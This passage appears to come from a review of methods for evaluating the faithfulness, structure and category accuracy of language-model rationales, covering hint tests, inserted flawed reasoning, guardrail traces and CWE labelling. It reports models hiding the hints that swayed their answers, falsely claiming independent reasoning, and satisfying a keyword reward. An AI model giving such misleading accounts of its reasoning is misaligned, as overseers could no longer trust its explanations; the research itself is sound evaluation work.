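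Newer models have acknowledged hints more often. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open-weight models on 498 multiple-choice questions, once without a hint and once with each of six kinds of hint. Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Young ran these tests in February and March 2026, and stronger models have appeared since, so the rates may not hold for the best current systems.

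Measured faithfulness also depends on which text the evaluator reads. A keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' working text, which they write before answering, but in only 28.6% of the answers. Young suggests that models recognise the hint and systematically suppress it in the answer. A simpler possibility is that answers are shorter and leave out a lot. In either case, a reviewer who receives only the answer will usually see no mention of the hint.

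#### The same rationales under different judges

The acknowledgement rate depends heavily on the method used to decide whether a rationale acknowledges the hint. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), Young used three methods to classify each of the 10,276 cases in which a hint had changed the answer. A program that searched for phrases such as "the professor suggested" found acknowledgements in 74.4% of cases. When a panel of three models also examined the cases that the program had missed, the rate rose to 82.6%. The rate was 69.7% when Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the hint served as a reason for the answer.

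The disagreement between the panel method and Claude varied greatly with the kind of hint:

| Hint | Program and panel | Claude Sonnet 4 | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone else's suggested answer | 97.3% | 53.9% | 0.06 |
| The model's supposed earlier answer | 68.6% | 35.5% | 0.11 |
| Answer in the question's metadata | 60.4% | 69.9% | 0.36 |
| Improperly obtained answer | 88.4% | 79.4% | 0.35 |
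| Answer revealed by the grading system | 80.6% | 77.7% | 0.42 |

For suggested answers, the two methods agreed on 56.5% of the 2,034 cases. Given how often each found an acknowledgement, they would have agreed on 53.7% by chance, so kappa is (0.565 − 0.537) / (1 − 0.537) ≈ 0.06. Only the panel method found an acknowledgement in 883 cases, and only Claude found one in 2 cases.

In a typical disputed rationale, the model mentions that a professor suggested B, then claims to have reached B through independent analysis. The program counts the mention, but Claude does not because the rationale presents the professor's view as incidental. Young considers both readings defensible. Claude's reading seems better for causal faithfulness. In every case in the sample, the model gave a different answer without the hint, so a claim to have reached B independently is probably false.

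Claude is not always the stricter judge, though. It generously accepted the vague phrase "expected format" as an acknowledgement of an answer hidden in the metadata. Young had no human labels to settle such cases.

The choice of judge can also change which model looks best. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 models under the panel method (98.9%) but seventh under Claude (68.3%), while OLMo-3.1-32B rose from ninth to third. DeepSeek-R1 scored 94.8% with the panel and 74.8% with Claude. The 2025 study had reported 39%, but it used another prompt and a different version of the model, so these figures do not establish whether DeepSeek-R1 became more faithful. Teams comparing models should therefore use the same judge for all of them, publish its instructions, and preferably report a second judge's results.

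### Inserting flawed reasoning

An evaluator can also alter the reasoning itself. *RFEval* (Han, Lee and Do, 2026) first has a model answer a question normally. It then gives the model the same question with the start of the reasoning already written, as a plausible but flawed argument for a different conclusion, and the model continues from there.

They call a model's performance on a question faithful if it meets three conditions:

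- In the normal run, the reasoning, any explanation and the answer all support the same conclusion, or the model explains the change.
- The same is true of the run with the inserted argument.
- The inserted argument changes the conclusion of the model's reasoning or its final answer.

Suppose a model normally labels the UDP record an attack. The evaluator inserts the argument "Video calls use UDP, so all UDP traffic is normal." The model could respond in several ways:

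| Response to the inserted argument | Consistent? | Influenced? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts it and answers "normal" | Yes | Yes | Faithful |
| Accepts it, then answers "attack" without explanation | No | Yes | Unfaithful |
| Ignores it, argues for an attack and answers "attack" | No | No | Unfaithful |
| Points out the error and answers "attack" | Yes | No | Unfaithful |

The second response is a clear failure because the model's stated reasoning leads to one label and it gives the other. The last response is harder to call a failure because the model found the mistake, explained it and returned to the correct answer. Under the published formula, it still scores the same as a response whose answer contradicts its reasoning.

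Han and colleagues built 7,186 questions across seven tasks, including mathematics, code and law. They used OpenAI's o3 to write the flawed arguments and GPT-5 to screen them, and graduate students reviewed a sample. They then tested 12 open models and used o3 to label which conclusion each part of an output supported. o3's labels matched those of human annotators with an F1 of 0.952.

Of the results, 49.7% were unfaithful. Qwen3-32B had the highest share of faithful results, 73.3%, while gpt-oss-120b had 27.5%. The faithful share was lowest on code (24.2%) and mathematics (28.1%) and highest on legal questions (70.2%). Han and colleagues suggest that a model working on code or mathematics has to repair an error to finish the problem, and often does so without saying so, whereas a legal question can allow more than one defensible argument.

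The 49.7% figure mainly measures how coherently models handle bad reasoning that someone else has placed in their output. Most failures came from inconsistency after the researchers inserted the argument, and inconsistency in the normal runs was comparatively rare. The figure therefore does not mean that half of these models' ordinary explanations were unfaithful.

Training seems to affect this ability. Han and colleagues compared two versions each of MiMo-7B and Olmo-3-7B, one trained on example answers and one that also received reinforcement learning, which mainly rewarded correct final answers. With reinforcement learning, the faithful share fell from 60.1% to 46.3% in MiMo-7B and from 61.4% to 50.9% in Olmo-3-7B. This result is plausible because a reward for the final answer doesn't depend on whether the reasoning is consistent with it, but two small model families are limited evidence.

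Han and colleagues also tested whether more accurate models were more faithful. After they controlled for the model and the task, the correlation was 0.09 (95% confidence interval −0.14 to 0.31), so accuracy would be a poor substitute for testing faithfulness directly. The weak correlation is partly a result of the method, which counts a model as faithful when it coherently follows a flawed argument to a wrong answer.

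The method requires direct access to the model's reasoning, which commercial services often prevent users from editing. When Han and colleagues put the flawed argument in an ordinary message instead, models frequently treated it as the user's opinion. Outside researchers can therefore apply this test more reliably to open models than to the leading commercial ones.

### When the tests disagree

The three approaches can give opposite results for the same rationale because they check different conditions. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) demonstrated this in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* by applying two other tests to rationales that had failed a hint test.

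In three small models, at least 80% of the rationales behind switched answers did not mention the hint. Zaman and Srivastava replaced each of these rationales with three dots and checked whether the answer changed. If it did, the rationale had contributed to the answer. For Llama 3.2 3B, the answer changed for up to 60% of these rationales. The researchers also trained the model to forget individual reasoning steps, and its answer changed for at least half of the eligible rationales. They conclude that a rationale that omits a hint may be incomplete without being unfaithful.

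However, the results are also compatible with rationales that influence the answer but leave out what led the model to it. Suppose a model sees the professor's suggestion, invents an argument for B, and then answers B because of that argument. Replacing the argument with dots might well change the answer, but the argument leaves out the suggestion that prompted it. In Barez and colleagues' terms, the rationale is causally relevant but not complete.

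Zaman and Srivastava measured both routes with a method called causal mediation analysis. Let x be the question, x + h the question with the hint, c the original rationale, and c′ the rationale that the model wrote after seeing the hint. P is the probability of the hinted answer:

direct effect = P(x + h, c) − P(x, c)

indirect effect = P(x, c′) − P(x, c)

Suppose a model initially gives the hinted answer a probability of 0.10. Adding the hint but keeping the original rationale raises it to 0.30, a direct effect of 0.20. Leaving out the hint but using the rationale the model wrote after seeing it raises the probability from 0.10 to 0.50, an indirect effect of 0.40. In this example, the hint influences the answer more through the rationale than directly.

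When the hint came from a professor, Zaman and Srivastava found indirect effects above zero in all three small models and on all three sets of questions, even though the rationales did not mention the hint. This is good evidence that rationales omitting a hint are not always written after the fact with no effect on the answer, but it does not make them accurate accounts of why the answer changed.

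They also generated many rationales per question and measured how often at least one in a batch mentioned the hint. For Gemma 3 4B and the professor's hint, the figure was close to 90% in batches of 16. They argue that an increase with batch size indicates incompleteness. But if each rationale independently had a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, at least one in 16 would do so 1 − 0.87¹⁶ ≈ 89% of the time, and someone who read only one rationale would usually miss the hint.

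The judge is another source of doubt. Zaman and Srivastava's judge matched their own annotations 80% of the time, but only 36% of the rationales it marked as mentioning the hint did so, and it caught only 31% of the rationales that mentioned it. They repeated the deletion and forgetting tests on rationales that contained no hint-related words, and the conclusions held.

Evaluators include a case in the hint test only if adding the hint changed the model's answer. A rationale that doesn't mention the hint therefore omits an influence that decided the answer, which is the kind readers most need to know about. The objection that such a rationale is merely incomplete is fair up to a point, because no explanation can include every influence, and a rationale that omits one may describe the others correctly. But calling the omission "incompleteness" does not make the rationale safer to rely on.

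For the traffic task, the most informative test would probably be to change the cited evidence to realistic values instead of deleting it. An evaluator could lower the packet rate and adjust the packet count, byte count and data rate to match, so that the record still describes a possible flow. If the model cited the packet rate but its label never changes, the rationale is suspect. The evaluator could also add a colleague's opinion to some prompts and, where the label flips, check whether the rationale mentions that opinion. Jiang and colleagues recommend running such interventions as a companion study to the rubric, and caution that a changed answer does not by itself prove the original explanation faithful. A label can depend on both the packet rate and the colleague's opinion, so a rationale that passes one test may still omit an influence that the other would reveal.

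## Structural compliance

An evaluator has to find the evidence a rationale cites before they can delete or alter it. In free prose this takes careful reading, and two evaluators may disagree about which sentences count as evidence. If the prompt requires a separate part for evidence, as in Zhou and colleagues' format of observation, evidence and conclusion, a program can extract it. A reviewer can then check each link, from the record to the evidence and from the evidence to the conclusion. They can also compare cases, for example by reading only the evidence for fifty alerts the model put in the same category.

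A fixed format can let a reviewer recalculate a result. In *MARS* (2026), a language model analyses suspected malware and gives each claim a category and a severity. A rule outside the model computes a score from those two fields, so anyone with the saved claims can repeat the calculation. The claims may still be wrong, and a second run may produce different ones.

### Three levels of structure

A rationale can comply with a prescribed structure at three levels:

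- Presence: the required parts are there, in the right order, and none is empty.
- Function: each part does its job, so the evidence part contains evidence.
- Connection: the later parts follow from the earlier ones.

Here are three explanations of the invented UDP record:

| Observation | Evidence | Conclusion | Presence | Function | Connection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The traffic is an attack." | "It is clearly malicious." | "Volumetric attack." | Pass | Fail | |
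| "One UDP flow sent 60,000 packets in 30 seconds." | "The packet rate is 2,000 per second." | "Application attack on the login page." | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| "One UDP flow sent 60,000 packets in 30 seconds." | "The port is receiving 16,000 kilobits per second." | "Volumetric attack, because the flow is using up bandwidth." | Pass | Pass | Pass |

A program can fully check whether each required part is present. Checking whether a part serves its function mostly requires judgement, although a program can reject an evidence part that quotes something that isn't in the input. Checking whether two parts connect also requires judgement, unless both are choices from a fixed list, in which case a program can compare them.

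Zhou and colleagues define structural compliance without specifying a level, so one reviewer could give the first explanation full marks and another could give it none.

### Are the parts there?

Many reasoning models write a chain of thought between two markers and then give their answer. *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang, 2026) sorts such outputs into four groups. Outputs in the first group have a valid trace, which is complete, has some content and is clearly separate from the answer. Those in the other three have an empty trace, no trace, or a truncated trace that never reaches its closing marker. The program that sorts the outputs agreed with human labels on all 100 hand-checked outputs, so human reviewers aren't needed to check whether a trace is present, at least for these models.

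The check is worth running because models can stop writing traces after fine-tuning. Twist and colleagues fine-tuned four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on about 2,700 chemistry questions. The sample responses had no marked trace, as is common in such datasets. After training, Qwen3-8B and Nemotron-7B produced valid traces on 0% of new chemistry questions, but their accuracy had risen to between 50% and 57%, so anyone tracking only accuracy would have missed the problem.

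Small formatting choices had large effects. Llama-R1-8B also fell to 0% when the training examples left out the markers, but kept 71% when they included an empty pair. Leaving the markers out was safer for Qwen3-8B on other tasks.

The sample responses from models that scored 0% still contained an explanation before the final answer, so these models may well have learned to put their explanations there instead of in the marked trace. An evaluator whose program extracts only the marked trace would have nothing to score.

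Losing the trace may also lower accuracy. After the chemistry training, Qwen3-8B in its default format produced valid traces on 60% of mathematical word problems and answered 80% of all the problems correctly. It was right 98% of the time with a valid trace, which implies about 53% without one. Some of that gap could be because the model dropped its trace on harder problems, but Twist and colleagues are right to recommend reporting the share of valid traces alongside accuracy. They also warn that a valid trace is not evidence of sound reasoning.

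### Do the parts do their jobs?

Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails*, had people check function and connection. A guardrail is a model that screens requests to another model and labels them safe or unsafe. Theirs, called ARBITER, has to write five things in order:

1. A safe hypothesis, which gives the strongest case that the request is harmless.
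2. An unsafe hypothesis, which gives the strongest case that it is harmful.
3. A deliberation, which compares the two and picks one.
4. The winner, "safe" or "unsafe".
5. The final label, with the exact words that make an unsafe request unsafe.

Most grounding checks miss evidence that a rationale omits, but this structure requires ARBITER to include the opposing case, so a reader can see what it took into account.

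Two annotators independently read the reasoning for 200 requests, half of them safe. They counted a trace as compliant only if each hypothesis argued for its own side and the deliberation chose between them. They also compared the choice in the deliberation with the model's later answers and with the reference label:

| Criterion | Annotator 1 | Annotator 2 | Raw agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
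| All three reasoning parts do their jobs | 84.5% | 85.0% | 95.5% | 0.83 |
| Deliberation matches the winner | 85.0% | 84.5% | 97.5% | 0.90 |
| Deliberation matches the final label | 85.5% | 85.0% | 97.5% | 0.90 |
| Deliberation matches the reference label | 79.5% | 80.0% | 97.5% | 0.92 |

The high agreement suggests that people can apply a functional definition of structure consistently if each part has one clearly stated job.

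A program also compared the winner with the final label and found that they matched 99.5% of the time. That figure overstates ARBITER's consistency because the winner and the label are two statements of the same answer. The program did not check whether the deliberation before them had reached that answer, which matters more to a reader. In about 15% of cases, it had not.

Some of these failures may come from the format's length limits. Islam and colleagues allowed 24 tokens for each hypothesis and 40 for the deliberation, so the model may sometimes have run out of space before choosing a side. Such a trace would fail on both function and connection, which would explain why the first three rows of the table are so similar.

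The final label also seems to be right more often than the deliberation. On the full test set, ARBITER wrongly flagged 13.5% of safe requests and missed 14.0% of unsafe ones, so it would correctly label about 86% of a sample split evenly between safe and unsafe requests, compared with 80% for the deliberation. A label based only on the deliberation could hardly be more accurate than the deliberation itself, so the label probably also depends directly on the request. Training encouraged this by giving the label ten times the weight of the reasoning.

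### Do the later parts follow?

*ReFIne* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2025) trained models to restate the problem, list the facts and write a plan before working through the solution, giving the answer and rating their own confidence. More than 99.7% of the outputs contained each of these sections once and in order. The researchers then examined how the sections connected by checking whether the solution followed the model's stated understanding, facts and plan.

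Four annotators first rated ten solutions by the 8-billion-parameter model on a five-point scale from "not aligned" to "fully aligned". Alignment was 98% with the understanding, 100% with the facts and 92% with the plan. These were school-level word problems, of which the model solves about 95%, so it had little reason to depart from a plan. Sun and colleagues later had online workers make 240 judgements on 80 problems, including competition mathematics and graduate-level science. The scores fell to between 83% and 94%, and were lowest for keeping to the plan on the two hardest sets.

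A lower plan score is not necessarily bad, because the model judge's instructions require it to fail any solution that skips, reorders or adds a step. A model would therefore lose the point for noticing and fixing a mistake in its plan, but not for following a bad plan exactly. A fairer criterion would accept a departure from the plan if the model explains it, as the prompt used to write ReFIne's training examples did.

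Sun and colleagues also ran an intervention to test whether the model used the earlier sections, which a perfect match would not establish. They took problems that the model had solved, multiplied every number in the first three sections by a random factor between two and five, and had the model write the rest again. The 8-billion-parameter model lost between 4 and 19 percentage points of accuracy, depending on the problem set, and the 1.7-billion-parameter model lost between 27 and 50.

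These results are good evidence that the sections influence the answer, but the size of the effect is uncertain because Sun and colleagues report no reruns with the sections intact. The small model gets about 25% of the graduate-level questions right, roughly what guessing would achieve with four options, so many of its correct answers were probably luck and some would have changed on any second attempt. A small drop can also be a good sign, because Sun and colleagues found that larger models often adopted the false numbers, then reread the problem and corrected themselves.

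#### Rewarding the words

Sun and colleagues also wanted solutions to refer back to the earlier sections. During training, the model received a third of the reward for references for each of the words "understanding", "facts" and "plan" that appeared anywhere in its solution. For the 8-billion-parameter model on word problems, this raised the share of solutions that mentioned each section from 25%, 66% and 50%, respectively, to more than 99%.

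The judge's scores for whether the solutions followed those sections hardly changed, from 0.98, 0.99 and 0.98 before this stage of training to 0.98, 0.99 and 0.97 after it. The model had learned to name the sections its facts came from, which helps a reader, but it was already using those facts. Claude Opus checked the references and judged that 92% to 98% drew on the section they named, so the model was not just inserting section names. However, a model that did so would have earned the same reward and received the same score from an evaluator who counted references.

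### Scoring the shape of an argument

All of these checks rely on a template. *TRACE* (Kim and Yang, 2026) scores the structure of reasoning that follows no template, using the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's model of argument. In this model, a claim rests on data, and a warrant is the reasoning that links the two. Backing supports the warrant, a qualifier expresses how certain the claim is, and a rebuttal raises an exception or objection. Kim and Yang add monitoring (checking one's own progress) and evaluation (judging the reasoning), both from psychology.

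A small classifier gives each sentence any of these eight labels that apply. A rule-based program then computes two numbers. State validity is the average similarity between each sentence's labels and the nearest combination on a list of allowed ones. Transition coherence depends on which labels follow each other:

coherence = ½ × ((good − bad) / all transitions + 1)

TRACE = 0.7 × validity + 0.3 × coherence

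A transition from a warrant to a claim is good, while a transition from one qualifier to another is bad. If a trace has 10 transitions, of which 4 are good and 1 is bad, its coherence is ½ × (0.3 + 1) = 0.65. With a validity of 0.80, its TRACE score is 0.755.

The classifier's labels are unreliable. Its average F1 was 0.67 against human labels for 400 sentences. It scored lowest on warrants, at 0.55, and these are the links a reviewer most needs to check.

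Kim and Yang computed the score for 26,320 traces from seven models on 39 benchmarks. Across the 273 combinations of model and benchmark, the average score correlated with accuracy at 0.74. That figure is probably too high, because they tried many sets of good and bad transitions on the benchmarks and kept the set with the highest correlation. Question difficulty could also produce much of the correlation, since models hesitate more and make more mistakes on hard questions.

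The score is less useful for comparing models. On competition mathematics, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet both scored 0.58, but DeepSeek-R1 solved 92% of the problems and Claude 32%.

In two of Kim and Yang's own examples, the structure of the reasoning did not match the correctness of its conclusion. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.86 on a chemistry question for an orderly argument that reached the wrong conclusion, that oxygen reacts faster in acidic solutions. A smaller model, GPT-oss-20B, scored 0.42 for correctly diagnosing a young man with six weeks of psychotic symptoms. Kim and Yang describe its reasoning as hesitant and structurally weak. But two of the sentences that got zero for validity ruled out other diagnoses, one because the case mentioned no stressful event and the other because the symptoms had not lasted six months. A clinician would want to see that reasoning, so the low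 score seems to be an error in the metric.

Kim and Yang found the same weakness when they used the TRACE score as a training reward. When it was the only reward, a small model's outputs shrank to a single claim with minimal evidence. When they also rewarded length, the model wrote well-structured reasoning unrelated to the facts. The structure helped only when they added a reward for correct answers. With all three rewards, the model solved 84.7% of word problems, compared with 77.9% with only the correctness and length rewards.

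### When every output passes

A structure score is uninformative when nearly every output gets full marks. *NotAI.AI* (2026) describes a system that detects AI-generated text and explains its verdicts. All 500 sampled explanations were in the required machine-readable format, and a program found that none mentioned features absent from the supplied evidence. Two models judging the same explanations still disagreed about some of them. A presence score would be meaningless for ARBITER, because the software prevents the model from writing its final output in any format except the required one.

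An output can also be valid when its explanation field adds no information. When ARBITER labels a request safe, its instructions require the explanation to be "safe prompt", which only repeats the label.

It is also uncertain whether structure makes reasoning much easier to read. Online workers compared solutions from the 8-billion-parameter ReFIne model with solutions from a version trained without the sections. They preferred ReFIne's 52.4% of the time and the other version's 46.7%, a difference that could easily be due to chance with about 240 judgements. They called ReFIne's solution clearly better 26% of the time and the other version's clearly better 10% of the time, so the format may help readers a lot in some cases and hinder them in others.

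Structured output can also make a model slower and less accurate. ARBITER takes about ten times as long per request as a version that gives no reasoning. On the 2025 problems from one mathematics competition, the 8-billion-parameter ReFIne model solved 57%, while the version without sections solved 68%. ReFIne's training also rewarded other things, such as well-calibrated confidence, so the sections may not explain the whole gap.

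Structural compliance matters mainly because evaluators need it to measure anything else. *Large Language Models as Explainable Cyberattack Detectors for Energy Industrial Control Systems* (2026) describes a detector that has to copy its evidence from the input. A program confirmed that every item was an exact copy, but a model could also score 100% by copying words at random. Because the evidence was in a separate list, the researchers could delete the cited items and run the detector again. The verdict flipped in 73% of cases, which is much better evidence that those items mattered.

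Islam and colleagues also deleted the words that ARBITER quotes from unsafe requests. On the test set that matched ARBITER's training data, this lowered its average probability for "unsafe" from 0.99 to 0.19. They could run this test only on requests that ARBITER had labelled unsafe, because its output for the others, "safe prompt", quotes no words to delete.

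## Taxonomy alignment

In the invented traffic example, one model correctly answered "attack" but called a UDP flood a protocol attack, a mistake that would not lower its accuracy. Similarly, a model that reviews code can correctly answer "vulnerable" but name the wrong type of flaw. If it reports that a program uses memory after freeing it, but the program never frees that memory, the developer fixing the flaw will look in the wrong place.

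Security researchers usually name types of flaw with the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a numbered catalogue maintained by the US non-profit MITRE. For example, CWE-787 is the out-of-bounds write, in which a program stores data outside the block of memory set aside for it. CWE is separate from CVE, which lists vulnerabilities in particular products. CWE entries form a hierarchy from broad weaknesses to specific variants.

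Taxonomy alignment has three parts:

- Naming: the rationale names a category that exists in the taxonomy.
- Definition: it describes that category correctly.
- Distinction: it cites features of the case that separate the category from similar ones.

Suppose a program copies 100 bytes into a 64-byte block of memory. A model that labels the flaw "a buffer confusion weakness" fails on naming, because CWE has no such entry. A model that labels it "out-of-bounds write" but defines that as using memory after freeing it fails on definition. A model that defines the term correctly but cites only a missing length check fails on distinction, because a missing check can equally cause an out-of-bounds read (CWE-125). To distinguish the two, the model needs to identify that the program writes 36 bytes past the end of the block.

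Checking whether a name exists in CWE takes some care, since the catalogue also includes groupings such as "authentication errors". *Adaptive Hierarchical Evaluation of LLMs and SAST tools for CWE Prediction* (2026) leaves these out of its scoring because they help people navigate the catalogue and do not describe specific weaknesses. Distinguishing one weakness from another takes more work. Nong, Du and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Reliable Are NVD CWE Labels?* that MITRE's entries rarely explain what a weakness is not. They had a language model write these boundaries for all 842 entries that MITRE allows people to assign directly, and an evaluator could use a list like this as a checklist.

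Zhou and colleagues' definition does not require the traffic features that support a category to rule out other categories. A high packet rate supports "volumetric attack", but a flood of TCP connection requests, which is a protocol attack, can also have a high packet rate. A reviewer who wanted the rationale to rule out other categories would also expect it to mention the protocol and packet type.

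### Detecting a flaw and naming it

*VULREAD* (Mukhtar, Yao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which R2Vul, an earlier system, analysed a function with a memory leak (CWE-401). R2Vul correctly flagged the function as vulnerable but attributed the flaw to CWE-763 and cited an unrelated CVE entry. The paper's caption mislabels CWE-763 as "Use-After-Free", which is CWE-416; CWE-763 is the release of an invalid pointer. Evaluators should therefore check that a rationale's number, name and description all refer to the same entry.

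Mukhtar and colleagues' own system, VulReaD, uses a knowledge graph, a database that links elements of code to 13 broad classes of flaw and to CWE entries. To train it, they had a larger model write a sound analysis and a deliberately flawed one for each function, then taught smaller models to prefer the sound one. They tested the systems on three datasets of real code, covering about 150, 267 and 140 CWE types.

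The table gives F1 for deciding whether a function is vulnerable, then two F1 scores for naming the CWE type. Micro-F1 pools all the answers, so common types count for more than they do in macro-F1. Macro-F1 therefore better reflects how well a system covers rare types.

| Dataset | System | Detection F1 | CWE micro-F1 | CWE macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiverseVul | R2Vul | 0.63 | 0.063 | 0.030 |
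| DiverseVul | VulReaD | 0.79 | 0.234 | 0.344 |
| R2Vul's own data | R2Vul | 0.69 | 0.067 | 0.028 |
| R2Vul's own data | VulReaD | 0.77 | 0.252 | 0.299 |
| PrimeVul | R2Vul | 0.58 | 0.059 | 0.036 |
| PrimeVul | VulReaD | 0.68 | 0.223 | 0.356 |

R2Vul's detection scores are respectable, but it almost never names the right vulnerability type. VulReaD does so much more often, but is still usually wrong. Most of its advantage in naming types comes from the knowledge graph. Without the graph, its macro-F1 for naming types on R2Vul's data was only 0.05, although its detection F1 was 0.64. VulReaD's macro-F1 is higher than its micro-F1, which is odd because models normally do best on common types. Perhaps the graph helps most with types that have few training examples.

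These CWE scores measure only whether a rationale names the right CWE type, although Mukhtar and colleagues describe them as reasoning accuracy. A program extracted the CWE numbers from each rationale and compared them with the reference, so a rationale with the right number and a nonsensical explanation would pass. VulReaD sometimes lists several CWE types and concludes that the flaw could be any of them. An evaluator can prevent that by requiring one main category. Sun and Meng's judge was stricter because it checked the root cause as well as the type of flaw.

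Some researchers give partial credit for near misses. *Calibration Without Comprehension* (2026) reports that, across eight models, an average of 86.5% of predictions were at the right level of the CWE hierarchy but in the wrong branch. Only 4.2% were exactly right, while random guessing among the test's 19 possible types would have been right about 5% of the time. Reaching the right level is weak evidence of accuracy, because a model can often do so by always naming a weakness of typical specificity. In one of the datasets that *Adaptive Hierarchical Evaluation* uses, 73 of the 121 functions have labels at the same level. Partial credit makes more sense for naming the correct type's parent, which describes the flaw in broader terms.

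### True and falsified definitions

Ejaz, Peña and Herbold (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology*, tested whether models know what technical terms mean. They took 4,618 definitions from an international standard for software vocabulary and made a false version of each. In 2,678 of them, a program removed a phrase, such as "of a neural network" from the definition of "hyperparameter". In the other 1,940, it replaced words with related but wrong ones.

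Six model set-ups classified every definition as true or false and generated an explanation for each answer. The researchers read 200 explanations from each set-up, including 50 for correctly accepted definitions and 50 for correctly rejected ones.

| Set-up | True definitions accepted | Accepted with wrong reasoning | False definitions rejected | Rejected with wrong reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
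| Claude Opus 4.6 | 74.6% | 20% | 63.0% | 12% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 37.8% | 2% | 94.4% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2, reasoning on | 33.2% | 0% | 96.1% | 0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 32.9% | 16% | 89.6% | 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.2% | 20% | 92.1% | 4% |
| GPT-5.2, reasoning off | 16.3% | 16% | 96.2% | 12% |

The "wrong reasoning" columns give the share of correct verdicts in the sample that were backed by wrong reasoning. Some models rejected a false definition for a fault they had made up, without mentioning the actual change. GPT-5.2 rejected almost exactly the same share of false definitions with reasoning on and off, but gave wrong reasons only with reasoning off. The difference is 6 answers out of 50, so it is suggestive at best.

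Most of the models rejected nearly every definition. The average of the two verdict rates for each set-up ranges from 56% to 69%, compared with 50% for guessing. A test with only false definitions would have made these models appear to know the terminology very well, so evaluators should also include true ones.

The explanations also show that the wrong verdicts had different causes. In 62% of the sampled cases where GPT-5.2 with reasoning rejected a true definition, its criticism was accurate, but it expected more precision than the standard requires. It also accepted a false definition of "standby redundancy" that no longer specified that the failure occurs in a primary element. Its explanation restored the missing detail, apparently without detecting that the definition lacked it.

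The models may understand terminology better than these scores suggest. Ejaz and colleagues' prompt template has a slot for the definition but none for the term. If the inserted text did not include the term either, the models had to guess which term was being defined, which could explain many of the rejections. Some shortened definitions are also arguably still acceptable. The researchers concede that people would struggle with one that describes a "conversational" system without specifying that the conversation is between the user and the system.

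### Technique purity

Propaganda researchers classify passages by technique, such as name-calling, appeal to fear or loaded language (emotionally charged wording). In *Reasoning for Propaganda Detection via Label-Guided CoT Optimisation*, Afroz, Vardhan and Akhtar (2026) rated rationales for "technique purity". A pure rationale discusses only the intended technique, and explains and applies that technique's definition correctly.

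In this system, a model writes a rationale for whether a news article uses a given technique, then picks out the passages that use it. The system repeats this for 25 rounds, using rationales for other articles as examples. It keeps a new rationale only if the resulting passages match the human annotations better than before. Eleven lay readers and nine experts rated 20 rationales from the start of this process and 20 from the end as poor, fair or good, without knowing which stage they came from.

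| Criterion | Raters | Rated good at the start | Rated good after 25 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technique purity | Experts | 0% | 83% |
| Logical structure | Experts | 0% | 67% |
| Clarity | Lay readers | 15% | 67% |
| Relevance to the text | Lay readers | 21% | 85% |
| Coherence | Lay readers | 25% | 74% |

The experts rated 60% of the rationales poor for technique purity at the start and none poor after 25 rounds. But the experts had also annotated the articles, and the system kept rationales that led to their annotations, so they may have favoured reasoning that reached their own conclusions. The process had also used the annotations for these articles, so rationales for new articles may be less pure. On new articles, the best version scored 0.364 for matching the annotated passages, compared with 0.285 for the same model with an ordinary chain-of-thought prompt.

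Technique purity also does not test whether a model can choose the right category, since the prompt specifies the technique. And it could penalise an accurate rationale, because real passages often combine techniques. For example, "Can we trust this crook?" raises doubt partly through name-calling, and a good explanation of that doubt would probably mention the word "crook". Raters should penalise a rationale for confusing two techniques, but not for correctly noting that both are present.

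### Disagreement over the categories

If experts disagree about a case's category, a rationale that departs from the reference category may be reasonable. The best-known agreement figures for propaganda come from *Fine-Grained Analysis of Propaganda in News Articles* (Da San Martino, Yu and colleagues, 2019). Two pairs of professional annotators marked passages in news articles and assigned each to one of 18 techniques. The pairs scored only 0.24 and 0.28 on gamma, which measures agreement on both the passage and its technique and has a maximum of 1.

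However, agreement on the passages alone was barely higher, at 0.30 and 0.34. The annotators mostly disagreed about where propaganda occurred, often because one had missed a passage, and much less about which technique it was. Each pair then settled on a final version with a third person. Individual annotators' agreement with that version ranged from 0.39 to 0.74.

Agreement between annotators also depends on the category scheme. In *Fine-tuning with Hierarchical Prompting for Robust Propaganda Classification Across Annotation Schemas* (2026), annotators of propaganda tweets had a kappa of 0.309 with categories based on the writer's intent, and 0.594 with another scheme. They often disagreed because several intents were plausible at once. In *When Agents Persuade* (Jose, Roongta and Greenstadt, 2026), three experts who read 200 AI-written articles agreed closely on whether each was propaganda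 (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.83), but only moderately on whether it used exaggeration or doubt. Fine-grained categories do not always produce low agreement, though. In *Detecting Propaganda Techniques in Code-Switched Social Media Text* (2023), two annotators who labelled techniques had an alpha of 0.76.

Category schemes change as well. Da San Martino and colleagues note that earlier lists of propaganda techniques had 7, 24 or 69 entries. *SemEval-2020 Task 11* (2020), a public competition, cut their 18 categories to 14, partly by merging whataboutism, straw man and red herring. Later researchers expanded the list to 23. A rationale that distinguishes a straw man from a red herring would therefore score no higher under the 2020 list. Evaluators should give the model and the raters the same version of the taxonomy and report which version they used.

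### When a departure is an error

Reference categories can be wrong even in a technical catalogue. The US government's National Vulnerability Database assigns CWE types to published vulnerabilities, and researchers widely treat these as correct. Nong and colleagues built a tool that infers the type from the code, the fix and the security advisory, and compared its answers with the database for 15,556 vulnerabilities. The two matched exactly in 49.7% of cases. In another 31.4%, the database's type was different but defensible, usually because two CWE entries overlapped. The tool flagged the database's type as contradicted by the evidence in 564 cases (3.6%), and the researchers reviewed these by hand and confirmed 434 as mislabelled. In most of the remaining 15.3%, the tool itself was presumably wrong.

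One of these vulnerabilities is in encryption software that could reuse a nonce, a number that must never be used twice with the same key because an attacker could then forge messages. The NVD classed the flaw as exposure of sensitive information (CWE-200), a consequence of the mistake. Under MITRE's rules, the label should be the root cause, which is nonce reuse (CWE-323). A model that answered CWE-323 and explained why would have found an error in the database, but an evaluator who compared only the CWE numbers would mark it wrong.

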